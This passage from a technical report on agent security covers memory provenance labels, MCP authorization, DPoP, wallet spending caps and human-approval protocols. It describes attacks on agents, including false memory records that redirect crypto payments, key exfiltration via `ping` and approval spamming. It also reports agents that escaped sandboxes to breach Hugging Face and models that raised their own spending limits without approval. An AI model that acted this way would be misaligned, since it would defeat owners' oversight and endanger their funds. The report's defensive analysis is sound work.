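These tests are synthetic, and the researchers gave IntentFlow the correct list of what each user had authorized. In practice a model has to produce that list, and a mistake in it can allow a call the user never authorized. In two of the test cases, the supposedly correct list included the attacker's address, and a check that relied on the list alone let both calls through.

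IntentFlow also does little to protect the content of a message. In its main test, 24 of 200 attacks succeeded, and all 24 changed content such as the subject of an email or the text of a file. An attacker could still get the agent to send a phishing message to the intended recipient.

### A false record in trusted memory

The Discord attack on ElizaOS would defeat a provenance check that treated the agent's memory as trusted. The attacker's address came from the conversation history, so the check would allow the payment. Ameur and colleagues tested 40 similar attacks, in which a trusted document contained a block of outside text, and found that provenance checks alone stopped none of them.

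Better labels could have stopped the payment. A perfect forgery leads the model to write the same call $a$ as a genuine record would, but a gate $G$ can also use a label that is stored separately from the text:

$$G(a, \text{owner}) = \text{allow}, \qquad G(a, \text{stranger}) = \text{refuse}$$

For this to work, the label has to identify who wrote the text. ElizaOS would have to label the whole Discord message with the account that sent it and ignore any names inside it. Identifying the platform isn't enough, because owners and strangers can both post on X.

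The label also has to last as long as the record. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that Fides, an earlier system for tracking information in agents, erases its labels at the end of each run. An attacker could plant a record in one session and use it in the next. MemLineage stores the label with the record and signs both, so changing the label invalidates the signature.

Summaries are harder to label because models paraphrase and combine what they read, and *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* notes that labels can get lost in the process. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents an auditing tool that reconstructs the links between source material and an agent's actions across memory and sessions. In 400 test scenarios, it found 93.5% of the cases in which material from a given source had reached a sensitive action. But the tool runs after the agent has acted, when a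 cryptocurrency payment is already final.

The cautious alternative is to give a summary the lowest trust level of any of its sources. In a busy group chat, almost every summary would soon count as untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the general problem "label explosion", in which everything carries every label and the labels no longer help anyone decide.

Under a particularly strict rule in *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), an agent that retrieves a memory from an untrusted source can't make any sensitive call for the rest of the session. The paper proves that an attacker who only sends emails can't get past this rule. But ElizaOS reloads recent messages from all its users, so under this rule any stranger could block all of the wallet's payments by sending a message.

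Checking individual arguments would be less disruptive. The stranger's message could stay in the context as long as the recipient came from the user's request. The message might still influence whether the model makes a payment and for how much, so both would need their own checks.

Owners also need a way to mark a useful record as trusted. The system in *PerMIT* (2026) shows the user the exact text and creates a new trusted copy if the user accepts it. This depends on the user reading the text carefully. Even a correct label only establishes who wrote a record, so a trusted record can still be wrong. For example, an owner's own note about a supplier's account can be out of date.

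Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave tracking origins across stored memories and summaries to future work, so their results don't show how AgentCap would handle the Discord attack.

### Fixed rules or better judgement?

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, first published in May 2026, makes the general case for putting the decision outside the model. It argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats a program. The same model can behave differently from one run to the next, and a small change in its input can produce a prohibited action, whereas a separate check applies the same rule each time.

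Rules also let an owner find out why the system refused a call, and let an engineer analyse a policy without thinking of every attack. If the owner removes a permission, everything the policy already prohibited remains prohibited. Retraining a model does not guarantee this, because improving it in one area can make it worse in another.

But a rule may permit more than its author realizes. Claude Code once let the model run `ping`, a command for testing network connections, without asking the user. An attacker could use it to send out an API key, because `ping` looks up the address it is given, and that address could contain the key.

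Patlan and colleagues are more sceptical of fixed rules. They argue that a list of approved addresses and a separate confirmation for risky payments would both make a cryptocurrency agent less useful. Traders often deal with new addresses, and an attacker may also find a way to change the list or trick a user into approving an address. If a person has to confirm each payment, the agent saves them little work. They would prefer to train models that understand financial responsibility and weigh risks as a professional auditor would.

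A list of approved addresses causes little trouble for a merchant with one payout account, because that account rarely changes. A trader who uses several new contracts a day would have to update the list constantly, and each update would give an attacker another chance to add an address.

Judgement is also useful for harms that the owner didn't anticipate. In the 50x leverage example, a limit would have protected Bob, but only if someone had thought to set one. A model with good financial judgement might have asked Bob whether he really wanted to borrow that much.

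However, this judgement depends on context that the attacker can write to. If the attacker adds a false record that Bob is an experienced trader who always uses 50x leverage, even a careful adviser might go ahead.

A more capable model might also find a way around the rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident at OpenAI in which agents under evaluation used a shared software-package service to communicate between sandboxes and reach the internet. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The paper attributes this to incomplete checks, since the package service could make outside requests on the agents' behalf. The diagnosis is fair, but almost any escape can be explained this way afterwards, and it leaves open whether developers can find all such routes before a capable agent does.

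The two positions overlap. Patlan and colleagues also want systems to verify where memories came from before authorizing an action, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that robust models reduce the burden on other defences. For an irreversible payment, the stronger case is for a rule outside the model that limits who can receive the money, while the model uses its judgement within that limit. It is still unclear how good that judgement could become. Patlan and colleagues fine-tuned a model to resist false memories, but they didn't test whether it could recognise a bad trade.

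## How far can the credential itself be limited?

A check on tool calls doesn't help if the agent, or a thief with a copy of its key, reaches the service by another route, but the service can still enforce its own limits. It can accept a token for only a few kinds of request, and a blockchain account can cap how much it pays out each day. These limits put a known bound on the loss, but they do little to stop an attacker from misusing what the owner did allow.

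### Scope and expiry

An OAuth token's scope is its list of permissions. Suppose an agent that summarises documents holds a token with only the `files:read` permission. If a hidden instruction makes the model try to overwrite a file, the broker attaches the token as usual, but the file service refuses the request.

A token can't be limited more finely than the service's list of permissions allows. If a mail service offers "send mail" but not "send mail to my colleagues", the owner has to grant the broader permission or none.

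If a token expires after an hour, a thief can use it for an hour at most, but that is enough time for an automated attack. Short lifetimes are more useful against old copies that turn up in logs and backups. They don't help against a misled agent, because its software fetches a new token when the old one expires.

### The current MCP rules

The Model Context Protocol launched in November 2024 with no authorization rules. According to Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, each later revision has added or changed some, most recently on 28 July 2026. Servers from the protocol's first year may still follow older assumptions.

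Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how a client, the agent's side of the connection, gets a token for a server:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it, points to its authorization server and should name the scope that the request needs.
2. The client opens a browser page where the user approves the access. The client has to state which MCP server it wants the token for.
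3. The authorization server returns a one-time code and should include its own identity. The client compares this identity with the one it recorded earlier and stops if they differ. Otherwise, a dishonest authorization server could trick the client into handing over a code from an honest one.
4. The client exchanges the code for an access token. It also presents a secret that it created at the start, so a stolen code is useless by itself.
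5. The client sends the token with every request, and the server must check that the authorization server issued the token for this particular server.

The last check, audience binding, stops a thief from using a token issued for a calendar server at a payment server. Its benefit depends on whether the authorization server supports it (Model Context Protocol, *Authorization Security Considerations*, 2026). The July revision also forbids a client from reusing its own login credentials with a different authorization server (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

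The rules on scope are softer. Clients should request only what they need, but if the server names no scope, the client falls back on everything in the server's published list. That list is supposed to be minimal. When a token turns out to be too weak for a request, the client asks for a new one with

$$S_{\text{new}} = S_{\text{old}} \cup S_{\text{needed}}$$

The union keeps earlier permissions from disappearing, but it also lets them build up. An agent that once needed `files:write` can still have it during a later task that only involves reading.

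Authorization remains optional in the protocol. Servers that communicate with the agent through a local process take their credentials from the environment, so none of these steps apply to them. In the survey of 7,973 live MCP servers cited in *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026), more than 40% offered their tools with no authentication, and all 119 OAuth servers tested had at least one flaw.

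### Why a server may not pass the token on

Many MCP servers call other services on the client's behalf. A calendar server, for example, may call another company's calendar service. The specification forbids the server from accepting whatever token the client sends and forwarding it, although that is the easy way to build one. The server must get a separate token from the other company.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons. If one token works at several services, an attacker who compromises one service can use the token at the others. Clients may also be able to use the token directly with the calendar company, bypassing the server's rate limits and monitoring. The logs become unreliable too, because the calendar company may record a request as coming from somebody other than the server that sent it.

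Separate tokens limit the damage from a break-in but do not prevent one. An attacker who takes over the calendar server still gets the tokens it holds for the calendar company.

The same document describes a confused deputy attack that needs no language model. Suppose an MCP server uses one fixed identity at the calendar company for all its clients. After a user approves access once, the company leaves a cookie in the user's browser recording the approval. An attacker registers a client with the MCP server and sends the user a link. When the user clicks it, the company finds the cookie and skips the consent page, and the MCP server sends an authorization code to the attacker's address. The attacker can then use the calendar as that user. To prevent this, the MCP server must ask the user to approve each new client before it contacts the company.

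### Binding a token to its holder

Audience binding limits where a token works, but anyone who has a copy can use it there. The July specification still uses bearer tokens. A stricter design binds the token to a private key that the client holds.

The usual method is DPoP, which the internet's main standards body published in 2023. The client creates a key pair, and the authorization server ties the token to the public key. For every request, the client then signs a short proof $\pi$ with its private key $k$:

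$$\pi = \mathrm{Sign}_k(\text{method},\ \text{address},\ \text{time},\ \text{unique label},\ \text{hash of the token})$$

With Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), the service verifies proof that the sender holds the matching key before it accepts the token. According to WorkOS, a company that sells login software, a stolen token is useless without that key, and the social network Bluesky already requires DPoP for every authorized request. IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* presents the method as an extra defence against unexpected leaks and also requires HTTPS. A newer proposal, Ambekar's *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Enveloped Proof of Possession* (2026), would combine the token and the proof in a single object, but it is still an individual draft.

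DPoP would have made most of the leaks in this report less harmful, because a log or a prompt usually contains the token without the key. If both are stored in the same settings file, a thief who copies the file gets both, so the key belongs in a broker or in secure hardware.

The proof covers the request's method and address but not its body, where a payment's recipient and amount would normally be. Covering the body wouldn't stop a manipulated agent, because the client would sign the attacker's values too.

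### Testing a fully hijacked agent

Dantuluri and Sundi propose a strict test for the whole arrangement, in which the attacker controls every word the model produces. The system passes if the agent still can't exceed the authority that someone explicitly delegated to it, can't use a stolen credential from another program, and leaves a record of who authorized each action.

They first built a default runtime that resembles common practice. One broad bearer token goes to the main agent and on to every sub-agent (a helper agent that takes over part of the task), and the model decides what is allowed. They then built a broker of about 160 lines. If the main agent wants a sub-agent to read an invoice, the broker works as follows:

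1. Each agent proves its identity with a certificate for the program it runs in.
2. The user's grant takes the form of a signed token that lists what the main agent may do.
3. The broker exchanges this token for a new one for the sub-agent. The new token permits only reading the invoice, works only for that sub-agent and soon expires.
4. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks the token's signature, holder and permissions and logs the chain of delegation.
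5. Revoking a token also disables every token derived from it.

If $A_0$ is the set of actions the user granted and $A_i$ the set held by the agent $i$ steps down the chain, then

$$A_0 \supseteq A_1 \supseteq A_2 \supseteq \dots$$

so handing a task on can never add authority. The broker blocked all four attacks that succeeded against the default runtime.

| Attack | What the hijacked agent or thief tries |
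|---|---|
| Confused deputy | Use the agent's authority for the attacker's goal |
| Token theft | Replay a copied token from somewhere else |
| Privilege escalation | Get a broader scope or call a tool outside the task |
| Compromised sub-agent | Use authority that the sub-task doesn't need |

Dantuluri and Sundi also tried 11 direct attacks on the broker, such as removing a restriction from a token, using an expired token, and delegating someone else's token. All 11 failed. The broker rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens, and each decision took about 2.6 millionths of a second. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent could reach 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 under the default runtime.

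These numbers are less impressive than they look. Trying random tokens won't forge a sound signature, so the 200,000 failures mainly show that the code handles malformed input correctly. The default runtime was built to give the sub-agent everything, and the broker to give it only what its task needs, so the difference between 8,100 and 1.5 confirms that the program works as designed. The attack did succeed in one boundary test, where an attacker who can present the victim's certificate can use the victim's token. The paper lists this as an assumption, and a DPoP key stored beside its token has the same weakness.

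The claim that the broker blocks confused deputies also holds only for misuse that falls outside the grant. If the grant allows payments to both Acme and Birch, a hijacked agent can pay Birch when the user meant Acme. The agent still passes the test because it hasn't exceeded its authority.

The experiments used no live model. The broker has not been connected to any real framework, and its code has not been released. The paper was written by employees of VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles. Its analysis of MCP is still useful. According to the paper, the July specification partially protects against token theft, mostly through audience binding, but leaves the other three attacks open by default. The specification has no way to narrow a token each time one agent delegates to another.

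### Where a wallet's limits live

A private signing key has no scope and never expires, so a limit has to come from something between the agent and the money.

A service can keep the key and check each request before signing it. Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, offers such a wallet for agents. Owners who customize the spending limits must set one each per transaction, day, week and month. Otherwise, the default limit is 100 USDC a month. Owners can also list permitted recipients and contracts (programs on a blockchain), with separate lists for each blockchain.

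Coinbase's *Policy Engine* checks each request against rules in order and rejects any request that matches none. One sample rule lets a wallet sign a transaction if the amount is at most 1 ETH and the destination is on an allowlist. The rule doesn't cap the daily total, so an agent could repeatedly send 1 ETH to an allowed address.

A smart account, which is an account controlled by a program, puts the limits on the blockchain itself. The program can accept several keys with different powers. Algithami describes this as separating the authority to transact from ownership of the key. The owner keeps the main key and gives the agent a session key, which allows only certain actions for a limited time.

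Coinbase's *Spend Permissions* similarly lets the owner set a spender, a token, an amount and a period, for instance 10 USDC every seven days. A contract tracks spending and blocks anything above the allowance. Someone who steals the spender's key can take what remains of the allowance in each period until the owner revokes the permission. The limit holds even if the attacker bypasses Coinbase's servers, because the blockchain enforces it.

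The remaining option is co-signing. The account accepts a transaction $t$ only with valid signatures from both the agent and a policy service:

$$\mathrm{valid}(t) = V_{\text{agent}}(t) \wedge V_{\text{policy}}(t)$$

A co-signing service adds its signature if the transaction obeys the owner's rules. A payment needs both the agent's key and the service's, so neither a thief with the agent's key nor a dishonest employee of the service can pay alone. If an attacker manipulates the agent's context, secure enclaves that all run the same model can all be misled, but a co-signer that applies fixed rules doesn't read that context. The owner needs a recovery key in case the service shuts down.

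| Wallet control | Where the check runs | A gap in the documented rules |
|---|---|---|
| Circle spending policy | Circle's service | The caps count only USDC and the digital euro EURC |
| Coinbase policy | Secure enclaves run by Coinbase | A user's wallet may sign a bare hash, whose content no rule can examine |
| Coinbase spend permission | A contract on the blockchain | It names a spender but no final recipient |
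| MetaMask Agent Wallet | MetaMask's service | Its trading modes don't apply to owners who bring their own key |

The hash in the second row is a short fingerprint of a transaction. Signing the hash has the same effect as signing the transaction, so an owner who permits this operation can make every other rule in the policy ineffective.

### Three days at 500 dollars

Suppose an agent's wallet holds \$40,000 and the owner caps spending at \$500 a day. An attacker plants a false record that redirects payments, and the owner notices after three days. If $B$ is the balance, $C$ the daily cap and $n$ the number of days before discovery, the loss $L$ obeys

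$$L \le \min(B,\ nC) = \min(40{,}000,\ 3 \times 500) = 1{,}500$$

With the cap, the owner loses at most \$1,500. Without it, the attacker could take all \$40,000 in the first minute. This limit doesn't depend on how the attacker misled the model or how well the model resists injections, so it is easier to rely on than an attack success rate.

How much an attacker can take depends on how the cap defines a day. If the cap resets at midnight and the theft runs from 11 p.m. on Monday to 11 p.m. on Thursday, it spans four calendar days, and the attacker can take \$2,000. A rolling limit, such as the one MetaMask uses, avoids this by always counting the previous 24 hours.

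Quick discovery matters more, because a daily cap of \$500 still lets an attacker drain the whole \$40,000 in 80 days if nobody notices. Adding a weekly cap of \$1,000 would slow the drain and also reduce the three-day loss to \$1,000. Coinbase's *Introducing Agentic Wallets* describes caps for each session and each transaction. With a session cap, the total loss depends on how many sessions the agent can start, so an owner needs to know what starts a new one.

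The cap also applies to the owner's legitimate payments. If those normally total \$200 a day, the attacker can take only \$300 before a real payment fails, and that failure may alert the owner to the theft.

Keeping less money in the wallet limits losses without requiring a policy. If the wallet holds \$800, the loss can't exceed \$800 unless someone adds money or trades with borrowed funds. This limit applies to every token and every attack in the rest of this section.

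### A ruinous trade on an approved exchange

An allowlist of contracts controls where the agent trades, not what it gets in return. Many blockchain exchanges hold a pool of two tokens and set the price so that the product of the two amounts stays constant. Say a pool contains 10,000 USDC and 10,000 units of a token, and ignore fees. An agent that pays 500 USDC should receive

$$10{,}000 - \frac{10{,}000 \times 10{,}000}{10{,}500} \approx 476 \text{ tokens}$$

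Pending transactions on a public blockchain are usually visible before they take effect, and Algithami describes how traders profit by inserting their own around them. An attacker who sees the agent's order first buys 5,000 tokens for 10,000 USDC. The pool now holds 20,000 USDC and 5,000 tokens, and the agent's 500 USDC buys only

$$5{,}000 - \frac{20{,}000 \times 5{,}000}{20{,}500} \approx 122 \text{ tokens}$$

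The attacker then sells the 5,000 tokens back for about 10,377 USDC and keeps the difference of 377. The agent's tokens are worth about \$125. The agent's trade stays within the \$500 cap, uses an approved exchange and sends nothing to the attacker's address.

Exchanges normally let traders set the minimum they will accept, and would cancel such a trade if it returned less. But the model often supplies that minimum, and manipulated context can set it to zero. A rule outside the model would have to compare the minimum with an independent price. MetaMask simulates each transaction before it executes, but a simulation that runs before the attacker's purchase would show a fair price. The company also advertises protection against this kind of reordering on blockchains that support it.

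The \$500 cap still limited the loss here because the agent paid in dollars. Selling some other token for almost nothing wouldn't count toward Circle's caps. Trades inside an exchange account can avoid a cap on outgoing money, since nothing leaves the account until somebody withdraws it. Coinbase opened such accounts to agents in June 2026, for derivatives as well as ordinary trades. With derivatives, one permitted order can put the whole deposit at risk, as in Bob's trade at 50x leverage.

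### An approval that outlives the agent

Most tokens on Ethereum have a function called `approve`, which lets another address take up to a stated amount later. Exchanges depend on it because a contract must be able to collect the tokens it is about to swap.

An approval moves no money when the agent signs it, so it doesn't count toward a cap that covers only transfers. Suppose a misled agent approves an attacker's address to withdraw up to a million dollars on Monday. The owner discovers the problem on Thursday and disconnects the agent, but on Friday the attacker collects every dollar token in the wallet. The allowance is stored in the token's contract and disconnecting the agent doesn't change it, so the owner also had to cancel the approval.

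Circle partly addresses this by counting the full amount of a USDC or EURC approval against the spending cap when the agent submits it, so a million-dollar approval would exceed the \$500 cap and fail. Circle acknowledges that its contract allowlist checks which contract the agent calls but not whom the agent approves, so an owner who allows the USDC contract also allows approvals to anyone unless they add a recipient rule. It also acknowledges that a spender can use an older allowance outside Circle, where none of the policies apply.

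Tokens other than USDC and EURC look more exposed because, as documented, the caps and the recipient rules for approvals cover only those two. An agent that sells another token through Circle's swap service needs that token's contract on its allowlist, so a misled agent could apparently approve an attacker to spend its entire holding of that token.

### Changing the limit

An attacker who can raise the cap isn't limited by it. Coinbase lets software change policies if its API key has the "modify policies" permission (Coinbase). If an agent's plugin holds such a key, the model can influence the rule that constrains it, which Mellafe Zuvic warns about. The owner should instead give the agent a key that can only request payments.

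Spend permissions carry a similar risk. In Coinbase's sample code, the same program controls both the account that grants the permission and the spender that uses it. This is convenient for a demonstration, but in a real deployment, an agent with credentials for both could presumably grant itself a larger allowance.

Circle confirms every policy change with a code sent by email, which gives little protection if the agent can read that mailbox. Cobo, another wallet company, locks the spending limits once the owner activates the agent's mandate, so a later prompt injection cannot raise them.

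Even a legitimate change can leave a gap in protection. To add one address to an existing list, a Circle customer has to reset the rule and enter the list again, so the wallet presumably has no list between the two commands.

### What the limits cost

Allowlists are inconvenient for anyone who often sends funds to new addresses, such as a trader who uses several new contracts a day. Ripple, for example, blocks transfers to an external address until that address has an enabled entry in the wallet's address book. An owner who tires of adding entries may eventually allow every address.

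Caps can also cause losses when an agent must pay quickly. For example, an agent that has borrowed money against a cryptocurrency deposit may need to add \$2,000 within minutes of a price fall to prevent a forced sale. The \$500 cap would block that payment. Raising the cap to \$2,000 would allow it, but would also raise the three-day loss from \$1,500 to \$6,000. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, treats this tradeoff as the central economic problem for such agents, because automation saves money only if the savings exceed the cost of checking and control. The best cap depends on the agent's job, so no single default will suit both trading and bookkeeping.

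The choice is harder when transactions are irreversible, because the owner can't recover whatever an attacker takes within the cap. MetaMask offers to cover losses of up to \$10,000 a month on eligible transactions that it has judged safe, which shifts part of the loss to MetaMask but doesn't reverse the transaction.

Escrow, in which a third party or a contract holds the payment for a while, can restore some of the missing delay. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a payment protocol by Stripe and Tempo in which the buyer's agent locks up a sum at the start of a session and then signs small vouchers against it, which should limit the session's loss to that sum. In another system, from Virtuals Protocol, the money stays in escrow until a separate evaluator agent decides whether the seller has delivered. Mao and colleagues point out that the evaluator is a new target. An attacker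 who misleads it can get the payment released when nothing has been delivered, without touching the buyer's key or exceeding the buyer's cap.

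## Does human approval of each use close the gap?

Human approval can stop misuse that stays within the credential's limits, because the user knows things that the rules don't contain. An allowlist that contains both Acme and Birch won't stop the agent from paying the wrong one, but a user who reads the request before the payment goes out knows which bill they meant to pay. In practice, people miss a lot of this misuse, and many systems don't ensure that the payment sent is the one the person approved.

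### What people catch

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people who don't work in software. In one group, 34 participants approved or refused each of 18 actions in an assistant's simulated day. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions, and the other seven, such as reading recent bank transactions, went beyond what the user had asked for. On average, participants blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions and allowed 94.1% of the required ones.

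Their judgement may have been somewhat better than that. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. The group blocked the other six actions about 68% of the time.

Asking less often didn't help. Another 35 participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant then asked, they approved 66.8% of the excessive actions, compared with 40.3% in the first group. The reason for the difference isn't clear. Yan recruited some of the second group later, without random assignment.

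Developers using Claude Code seem to refuse much less often. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't show that the approvals were wrong. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. A careful user who refuses those 10 and 60 harmless ones approves 93%, and so does a careless user who allows all 10 and refuses 70 harmless ones. Telling the two users apart requires knowing which requests were dangerous.

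In a study commissioned by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers were shown a clearly dangerous command in one prompt partway through a coding session. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains part of the low refusal rate, but even fresh testers approved most of the dangerous commands. An automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

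Anthropic published these results to support making that check the default, and the testers' own projects were not at risk. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that when the check misses a dangerous action, it has usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

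Yan's participants only had to supervise, and they read plain descriptions that included the recipient or amount, while Anthropic's testers were trying to finish a coding task. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that approval prompts in real products typically show a raw command on a single line, so most are closer to the prompts Anthropic's testers saw than to Yan's.

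*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative, and some reports involved both. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time.

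Even a clear prompt may leave out what the user needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that this information may lie outside the action being approved. For example, sending a customer a report looks harmless unless the user knows that the agent pasted a password into the report three steps earlier.

One remedy is to ask for approval only when it matters. Anthropic cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84% with a sandbox that lets the agent edit its own workspace freely and blocks the network by default. Experienced users instead approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting can work for code, which a developer can usually restore, but it comes too late once the agent has signed a cryptocurrency payment.

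### What an approval has to cover

In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) set two conditions for an approval to protect anything. A compromised agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must commit to exactly the action that runs.

The second condition covers more than the name of the tool. An approval to pay Acme \$400 should specify:

- the operation, which is a payment using one particular credential
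- its values, including the recipient, the amount and anything else that affects the result
- its freshness, through a one-time number and an expiry time, so that nobody can use the same approval again next week

European rules for remote payments already require something similar. The code that authenticates a payment must be linked to the amount and the payee, and it becomes invalid if either changes.

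In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, attacks that changed or reused an action after approval always succeeded when the approval covered only the session, but never when a gateway tied each approval to the exact action. The researchers also examined existing agent software and found that the action could still change after approval in four of the eight systems where they could measure this.

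### SUDP, step by step

*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of approval with credential isolation. The protocol adds a custodian, a credential broker that can't use a secret until the user approves a particular operation. The user approves with a passkey, a private key that stays inside a phone or another device and signs after a fingerprint or similar check.

During setup, the custodian encrypts the user's credentials so that opening them requires a value derived from the passkey. To pay Acme's invoice, the protocol then works as follows:

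1. The agent proposes the payment. Its request contains a placeholder for the credential. The system turns the request into a standard description $o$ of the operation, with the recipient, amount, expiry time and number of permitted uses.
2. The custodian creates a random number $r$, valid for a few minutes, and sends it to the user's device with $o$.
3. The device displays the operation. If the user approves, the passkey signs

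$$\beta = H(\text{label} \,\|\, r \,\|\, H(o))$$

   where $H$ calculates a hash, or short fingerprint, and $\|$ means joining pieces of data together. The same use of the passkey produces the value that opens the encrypted credentials.

4. The device sends the custodian a grant containing the operation, the signature and that value. The agent may relay the grant only in encrypted form.
5. The custodian marks $r$ as used, checks the expiry time, calculates $\beta$ again from the operation it received, and verifies the signature.
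6. The custodian opens the credential, makes the payment and returns only the result to the agent. A single-use grant is now spent.

If the agent replaces Acme with Birch after the user signs, $H(o)$ changes and the signature no longer matches. If the agent resubmits the original grant, the custodian rejects it because $r$ has already been used.

Yu and colleagues define four core properties for such a system. The first three rule out misuse, and the fourth rules out the agent stealing the credential.

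| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Authorization verifiability | Every use of the credential has an approval that the system can attribute to the user |
| Operation binding | An approval for one operation can't cause a different one |
| Use boundedness | The agent can't exceed the number of uses or the time that the user approved |
| Confidentiality under requester compromise | An attacker who controls the agent doesn't obtain the credential |

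Yu and colleagues rated existing systems on the same properties. "Partly" means that a property depends on an outside component or an optional configuration.

| System | Agent can't obtain the credential | Verifiable approval | Bound to the operation | Bounded use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bearer token | No | No | No | No |
| HashiCorp Vault's pattern for agents | No | Partly | No | No |
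| Aegis, a credential proxy | Yes | No | No | No |
| Claude Agent SDK proxy | Partly | No | No | No |
| IronClaw, a secure agent runtime | Yes | No | No | No |
| SUDP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The researchers wrote the definitions, rated their own design, and rated the others from public documentation. A "no" means only that a system doesn't establish the property as they define it, and some of these products were built to solve a different problem. But the main pattern is that credential proxies can protect the key without tying its use to a request the user approved, and that doesn't depend on fine judgements.

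SUDP's security proofs are written by hand, and the researchers leave computer-checked proofs to future work. The proofs also rely on the description $o$ being complete. For example, for a trade on a blockchain exchange, $o$ has to include the minimum amount the trader will accept, or the agent could set it to zero after the user signs.

### A valid signature on a bad request

SUDP carries out whatever the user signs. If a forged invoice gives a new account for Acme and the user believes it, the user will approve the payment. The device will have displayed the account correctly, but the custodian will pay the thief. The user can catch the fraud only by checking the account against a source that the attacker didn't write.

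An agent under an attacker's control can also misdescribe its request. Kodathala and colleagues compared approval screens written by the agent with screens that trusted software generated from the call itself. In their simulations, the attacker succeeded 54% of the time with the agent's description and 3% with the generated screen, provided the approver compared the screen with the task. For a simulated approver who believed the agent's explanation whenever it appeared, the generated screen helped only after the researchers removed that explanation.

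Fifteen language models also acted as approvers. They caught 30% of attacks when shown the agent's description and 98% when shown the generated screen. With the generated screen, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. No people took part, so it is still unknown how much a better screen would help a distracted user.

### The cost of asking

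The protocol added less than a millisecond to each call in the researchers' test, so nearly all of the delay comes from waiting for the user to decide. Participants in Yan's study who decided on every action took about eight seconds for each one. At that speed, 100 approvals a day would take about 13 minutes, and the user might give the later ones much less attention.

SUDP lets users approve more than one use with a single standing grant, which might allow an agent to read an inbox for a day. But during that day, an attacker who manipulates the agent's context can make it read any message the grant covers, without another approval. For payments, a spending cap would at least limit the loss. Yu and colleagues haven't tested how many approvals real work would require.

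Kodathala and colleagues simulated approval policies with an approver who grew more careless with each prompt. Attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions when the system never asked for approval, 35% when it asked about everything, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. Most of the attacks that succeeded under the last policy used actions it allowed without asking. The ranking of the policies depended on how quickly the researchers assumed people tire, so the small gap between 35% and 31% isn't a reason to prefer either of those two policies.

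An agent can also keep sending approval requests until the user gives in. In the same simulations, limiting the number of requests reduced this attack's success rate from 100% to between 45% and 60%.

SUDP also has a technical weakness. Its custodian, like other brokers, briefly holds the real credential in memory, where malicious code could copy it. Yu and colleagues recommend running the custodian in a secure enclave. A thief who copies only the custodian's stored data can't decrypt the credentials without the user's passkey.

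### An approval device that the agent can't use

Requiring approval adds little security if the agent can grant it itself. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial agent wallet in *I-HITL* and found that nine of ten models raised their own spending limit without human approval in at least one run, even though no attacker was involved.

They also proved that no approval protocol is secure if everything between the person and the service passes through a computer that the agent controls. In their model, the agent sees everything the person sees and can send anything the person could send, so the service can't tell which of them approved. Secure approval therefore needs a trusted device that the agent doesn't control.

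A separate device isn't automatically good enough. The person needs a protected way to communicate with it, such as a button that software can't press and a screen that other programs can't imitate. The service also needs evidence that the approval key belongs to that device. Breckenridge and colleagues assessed several common options:

| Device or method | Suitable? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
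| Ledger hardware wallet with a key that can't be exported | Yes, with a purpose-built app | It has its own screen and controls, and can prove where the key came from |
| The same wallet with a key derived from a recovery phrase | Only if the owner is honest | The owner could give the key to the agent |
| Countersign, the researchers' phone app | Yes | It combines a verified app, a hardware-held key and a biometric check |
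| Security key with no screen | No | The user can't see on the device what it will sign |
| Typical push-approval app | No | The service can't verify where the key is held |
| Code sent by text or email | No | It provides neither a trusted screen nor a verifiable key |

In SUDP, a passkey signs the fingerprint of an operation without displaying the operation, so the user depends on the software that draws the approval screen. Yu and colleagues assume this software is trustworthy. If the agent controls it, the agent can display a payment to Acme while the passkey signs a payment to Birch.

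Kodathala and colleagues found no measurable benefit from using a phone instead of a trusted approval screen on the agent's own computer. But their simulated attackers never took control of that screen, so the experiment couldn't detect the main advantage of a separate device.

Approval also depends on the phone being secure, because Countersign relies on the phone's operating system to keep other apps from interfering with the approval screen. On Android, the service can get evidence from Google that the system is unmodified, but on an iPhone it has to assume this. If the owner lets the agent operate the phone too, that would weaken the separation between the agent and the approval step, although software alone still couldn't supply the fingerprint or face that Countersign requires.
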